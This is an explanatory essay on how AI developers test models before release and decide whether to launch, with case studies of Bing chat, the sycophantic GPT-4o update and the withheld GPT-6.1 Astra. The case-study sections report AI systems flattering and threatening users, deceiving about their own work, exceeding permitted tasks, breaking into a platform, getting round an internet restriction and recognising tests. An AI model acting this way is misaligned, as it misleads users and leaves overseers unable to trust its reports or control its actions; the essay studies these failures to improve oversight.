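A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good builds. A build that fails once in a thousand sessions has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. If the company considers that rate acceptable, it should run more sessions and allow an occasional failure, instead of dismissing the first failure after seeing it.

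The upper limit isn't a prediction, because it depends on how much the company has tested a build. A build with 300 clean sessions has a limit of about 1%, and one with 3,000 has a limit of about 0.1%, but the second build may be no safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in decision calculations as a precaution may backfire. It recommends starting from everything already known about the likely rate, then updating that with the new results.

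This recommendation is especially useful when testers return. Suppose they found a fault in 2% of sessions with the last build and in none of 300 sessions with the new one. If the rate were still 2%, they would see no faults by chance in only about one round in 430. But if the developer did nothing that could have fixed the fault, the most likely explanation may be that the testers have stopped provoking it. The 3/n rule assumes that the sessions could have revealed the fault.

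When little is known beforehand, the starting assumption can matter a lot. After 300 clean sessions, two common ways of representing ignorance give average estimates of 0.33% and 0.17%. If a decision depends on which estimate is used, it needs more evidence.

### A serious worry from one tester

Sometimes a tester thinks something is wrong with a build but can't measure it. For example, an experienced tester may feel that a build agrees slightly too readily with people who sound distressed, even though it has passed every formal test.

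Such a worry can outweigh a pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this tester has such a worry about 30% of unacceptable builds and 5% of acceptable ones. The worry multiplies the odds that the build is unacceptable by six. The chance that it is unacceptable rises from 5.3% to 25% after one pass, and from 1.2% to 6.9% after two independent passes. A company could estimate the real figures by recording its testers' worries before each release and checking later which ones proved correct.

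After releasing a version of GPT-4o that was too flattering, OpenAI promised that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could block a launch. It also committed to acting on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. The rule is sensible but doesn't specify how strong a signal has to be to block a launch. If each of 60 testers has a 2% chance of reporting a vague worry about an acceptable build, there is a 70% chance that at least one will, so giving each tester a veto would stop most good releases.

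If a tester raises a serious worry, the company should hold the launch until it has investigated. The tester can describe the worst example and what a normal user might have done next. Someone outside the model team can then try to reproduce it, and new testers can talk to the model about the same subject without knowing what the worry is. If the problem could develop over weeks, a day of short chats won't settle it. The company should write down its conclusion, including any reason for releasing the build anyway, and show it to the tester, who may notice that the investigators tested the wrong thing.

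### The cost of delay and the cost of a bad release

Delaying a release has drawbacks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that the company believes the pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company's stronger requirements slow releases, and mentions GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back. A delay can also hurt users, particularly if their current version is worse than the one in testing.

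A company can compare these costs with the risk of a bad release. Suppose a delay costs $1 million a week, three more weeks of repairs would make the build acceptable, and releasing an unacceptable build would do $100 million of harm. The delay would cost $3 million in total, so the company should release without the repairs only if the chance that the build is unacceptable is below 3%.

In the running example, the company shouldn't release after one pass, because a 5.3% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $5.3 million. After two independent passes, the expected loss is $1.2 million and the company should release. If the second round copied half of the first round's verdicts, the expected loss is $3.4 million and the company should still wait. If the company wrongly treated that second round as fully independent, it would release the build.

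The same numbers can be used to decide whether a second round is worthwhile. If it takes a week, it costs about $2.5 million on average, including the week itself, three weeks of repairs for the builds that fail, and the harm from bad builds that pass. Going straight to repairs costs more, at $3 million. If the second round merely repeats the first, it adds a week's delay and leaves the decision unchanged.

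The estimate of harm is usually the least reliable part of such a calculation. A company's accounts show what a delay costs, but much of the harm from a bad release falls on users and may never appear there. The company should also demand a lower chance of failure for a model that people can download than for one that runs on its own computers, even if the two behave identically. It can withdraw the model it runs itself, perhaps within days, but it can't recall downloaded copies.

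### Who can stop a launch

A rule has little force if the only people who can apply it are those who most want to launch. The large developers divide the authority differently:

| Developer | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff and usually from outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
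| Google DeepMind | Expert reviewers | The Launch Review forum |

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's arrangement. The company now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before outside release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* describes the Launch Review forum, which approves the company's model releases. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin and objects to its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

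At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision after executives approve a risk report. But they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. An extra check seems useful here, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive.

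Medical trials offer another model. According to the University of Washington slides, a trial's monitors make recommendations to its sponsor, who makes the final decision but almost always accepts them. A recommendation can therefore be nearly as strong as a veto if ignoring it is unusual and embarrassing. An AI company could get some of this effect by sending its confirmatory testers' verdict to the board as well as the executives, and by requiring anyone who overrules it to explain why in writing.

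Testers also need a way to report concerns. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, to a choice of recipients, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But a crowdworker worried about a build's manner isn't on the staff and may not be reporting a breach. The release rule should name a person outside the model team who receives such concerns and can put the launch on hold for a few days without permission. Someone more senior should decide when to end the hold, after reading the tester's report and not just a summary of the scores.

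## Three release decisions and what the testers had seen

Outsiders rarely learn what testers told a company before a launch. In three cases, enough is public to trace the evidence from the testers to the release decision: Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release.

These cases are public because something went visibly wrong or the company announced its decision. They can show how a fault gets past a group of testers, or how a company weighs a warning against good numbers, but not how often either happens, since a launch that worries testers and then goes well rarely makes the news.

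### Microsoft's Bing chat, February 2023

Microsoft launched the new Bing, which combined its search engine with a chatbot based on GPT-4, as a limited preview with a waiting list. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), testing had begun in the late summer of 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model without added safeguards. A team of experts from several fields then red-teamed the Bing chatbot in "numerous rounds" before the preview. Other people, whom Microsoft calls stress-testers, looked for shortcomings without attacking it. Microsoft doesn't say how many rounds or testers there were, or how many people took part more than once.

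None of this seems to have prepared the company for long conversations. The New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, recall that the early chatbot made threatening comments and told one of the newspaper's columnists that it loved him. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of the preview, traces the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggests that the model lost track of which question it was answering and tended to pick up the tone of the person asking. A tester who asked only a few polite questions would have met neither problem.

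The average rating gave no hint of this. In the same week, 71% of users gave the AI's answers a thumbs-up.

Microsoft announced in a follow-up post, also called *The new Bing & Edge*, that it was limiting the chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It added that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Testers who chatted as users did would therefore have needed about 100 conversations to produce one that long, and testers working through a list of tasks would probably have needed more.

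Some days later, Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge* that internal testing wouldn't typically find such long and intricate sessions, which was why it was testing in public. This is only partly convincing. A company can't foresee everything people will do with a chatbot, but it can ask ten testers to keep talking for two hours, as a few users did in the first week. If Microsoft's account is complete, it had no warning to overrule, because its testers hadn't used their sessions in a way that would have produced one.

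The limit on turns was a crude fix, but it worked for everybody, whatever they typed. Many people who wanted long chats complained. Microsoft soon raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. By June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

Microsoft was changing the chatbot daily during the preview, so it wasn't strictly a round. Someone who complained in the second week had used a different build from someone who complained in the first, which made it harder to tell whether any one change had helped.

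### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI launched a new version of GPT-4o despite a warning from its own testers. Its engineers had made many candidate versions, each with slightly different training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some of its users. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

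Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good too, but some of the staff who do OpenAI's "vibe checks" said the model "felt" slightly off. The company considered holding back the update because of these impressions alone, but launched it because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. One of them jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot told them the plan had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

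### Why the users' approval was weak evidence

The update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. But the A/B test also measured these ratings, among other things, so the company was partly testing for the same approval it had trained the model to earn. It would probably have got a good result whether the answers had become more useful or merely more agreeable.

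More users wouldn't have solved this. Suppose people choose the new build in 55% of 10,000 side-by-side comparisons. The standard error is about half a percentage point, so the company can be practically certain that users like these prefer the new build. But it still doesn't know whether they prefer it for the clearer explanations or the compliments.

OpenAI admitted another weakness in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*: it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who is constantly praised may eventually stop trusting the praise they have earned. But the weekend's complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about the average user. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, and most users may have kept liking the update until OpenAI withdrew it.

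An average also reveals little about the people flattery could hurt most. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. By the 3/p rule, a test would need about 4,300 randomly chosen users for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and that person's thumbs-up would carry the same weight in the average as anyone else's.

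### What the experts noticed and what they missed

Unlike most of the A/B test users, the experts could deliberately compare the update with earlier builds, and they noticed a change. But OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) because some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so a tester who complained that the model gushed may have been describing sycophancy without using the word, which would have alarmed somebody. A more specific brief for testers might have helped. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had none.

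The experts may also have been comparing HH with a version that was already too flattering. OpenAI had released the previous version, which it called GG, in late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote after the launch that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic and annoying. If the experts compared HH mainly with GG, they would have noticed only the added flattery, and "slightly off" would have described it fairly. This is a guess, but it would be an ordinary case of tester drift. Running the same flattery test on every version since GPT-4o's launch would have shown how much the model had changed in total.

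Testers can also become fond of the thing they are testing. In 2024, outside red teamers had early access to GPT-4o's new voice feature. They said "thank you" to it more often, and when testing ended some told it "I'll miss you". This helped persuade OpenAI to study its users' emotional wellbeing for the first time, together with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.)

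OpenAI already knew how to look for slow effects, but in April 2025 its research on emotional reliance was still separate from its pre-release checks. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was generally true. Quick vibe checks would have missed this effect too, because a tester with an empty account would not have seen it.

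### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI published its explanation a week after the launch. The New York Times report appeared in November, after its reporters had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. The two accounts agree about the outcome but describe the warning differently:

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
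| The experts' objection | The model felt slightly off, and some testers were concerned about its tone and style | The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users |
| Attention to sycophancy | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | The team created a Slack channel to discuss it |
| The case for release | Good automatic tests, and users who liked the model | Users who preferred the answers and came back more often |
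| The version restored | An earlier one with more balanced responses | GG, which was also sycophantic |

The difference matters because a company can check a complaint about over-the-top praise in a day or two, but can't do much with "slightly off". Both descriptions may be accurate, since some testers may have named the problem while others didn't, and whoever summarised their views for the launch decision may have made them vaguer. OpenAI has an interest in remembering the warning as faint, while employees speaking after a public failure have an interest in remembering it as clear. The newspaper cites one team member for the remark that HH felt off, and three employees for the existence of the Slack channel.

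Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Those metrics included which answers people preferred as well as how much they used the product, so the quote doesn't quite mean that OpenAI overruled its experts to increase use. But by then the number of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the results it takes from A/B tests, but doesn't single out daily return.

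The newspaper also describes the vibe check as a further test after HH had won the A/B test. If so, the experts were objecting to a version that already had good A/B results, which is harder than raising a doubt before anyone has seen the results. A company could avoid this by collecting the experts' opinions before showing anyone the A/B results.

Even the clearer version of the warning isn't enough to judge how reliable these experts are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it's unclear from either account whether HH was the only one that bothered the experts.

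### What OpenAI promised

The return to GG removed the most obvious flattery but not all of it. Using the last release as a safe fallback has this drawback because that release passed the same incomplete checks. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a problem that continued through the spring and summer.

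In May 2025, OpenAI said it would block launches over bad behaviour, even if the evidence was only qualitative, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would try an opt-in "alpha" phase, add tests for sycophancy, and improve its other automatic tests and A/B experiments. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Some of these changes are visible in 2026. On 7 October, OpenAI published a safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an incremental update to two models. It covers deception towards users, hallucination in cases that users had flagged, and simulated conversations about mental health. In early 2025 an update of that size might have come with a few lines of release notes. What happened to the alpha phase is less clear. OpenAI promised it only "in some cases", so a launch without one wouldn't break the promise.

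The commitment to act on qualitative signals is the hardest to check from outside, because outsiders usually don't learn about launches that were called off. Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

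OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a successor to GPT-6 Astra that could do more complicated work with less human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Internal tests had found two main faults. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. For example, a model asked to summarise someone's invoices shouldn't log in to their supplier's website to look for missing ones. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes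 relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a task is complete. The improvement and the fault may well have had the same cause. A model that has learned to keep going when a web page won't load may also keep going when it lacks permission. As with flattery, users might have rated this persistence highly, at least until the model did something they didn't want.

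The public accounts don't establish whether human testers were involved. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model misled "testers", but that word is the outlet's paraphrase, and the tests may have been automated. The case therefore offers no evidence about returning testers, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because a few experts felt uneasy.

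OpenAI did have automatic tests for both kinds of fault. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users about coding work, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. The card also describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Without the safeguards used in the released product, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

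A score of zero on one test is only limited evidence of how a model will behave. Mint reports that UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The two sets of tests measured different situations, and a model that has improved on the kind of incident its developer had in mind may still do worse on another kind. This is a good reason to have outsiders design some of the tests.

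In September, OpenAI had a named fault, tests for it, and an earlier model for comparison. It had none of these properly in place for flattery in April 2025. Deception was also on the list of blocking concerns it drew up after the GPT-4o update. But the circumstances were unusual. The company was under heavy scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and it had just paused training of its most capable models after a different model got round a restriction on internet access. It might have released GPT-6.1 Astra in a quieter month. Holding Astra back also left the company with something to sell, because it released a cheaper model from the same generation the next day. Wheatley (2026) covered that release in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*.

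OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If the rewards closely resemble the tests that caught the fault, such training can teach a model to pass those tests without fixing the fault more generally. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

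The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. But according to the system card passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. The blogger concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone don't show this, but a good score is less reassuring when the model recognises tests more often.

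OpenAI seems to have begun looking for this fault around the time of the September decision. A test called "Blocker Deception" is listed in the contents of its October report on GPT-6 Sol and Luna and of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but not in the contents of the GPT-6 Astra card from early September. The timing suggests a connection with GPT-6.1, though OpenAI may already have been preparing the test or may have renamed an older one.

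In September, Jain cited the way GPT-6.1 Astra reported on its own work as one reason for holding it back. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which was worse in this respect than the model its customers already had. GPT-6.2's omissions may be much milder than GPT-6.1's, and OpenAI may have been right to accept them. But the statements reported in September included no figure for the standard GPT-6.1 had missed, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or a lower one.
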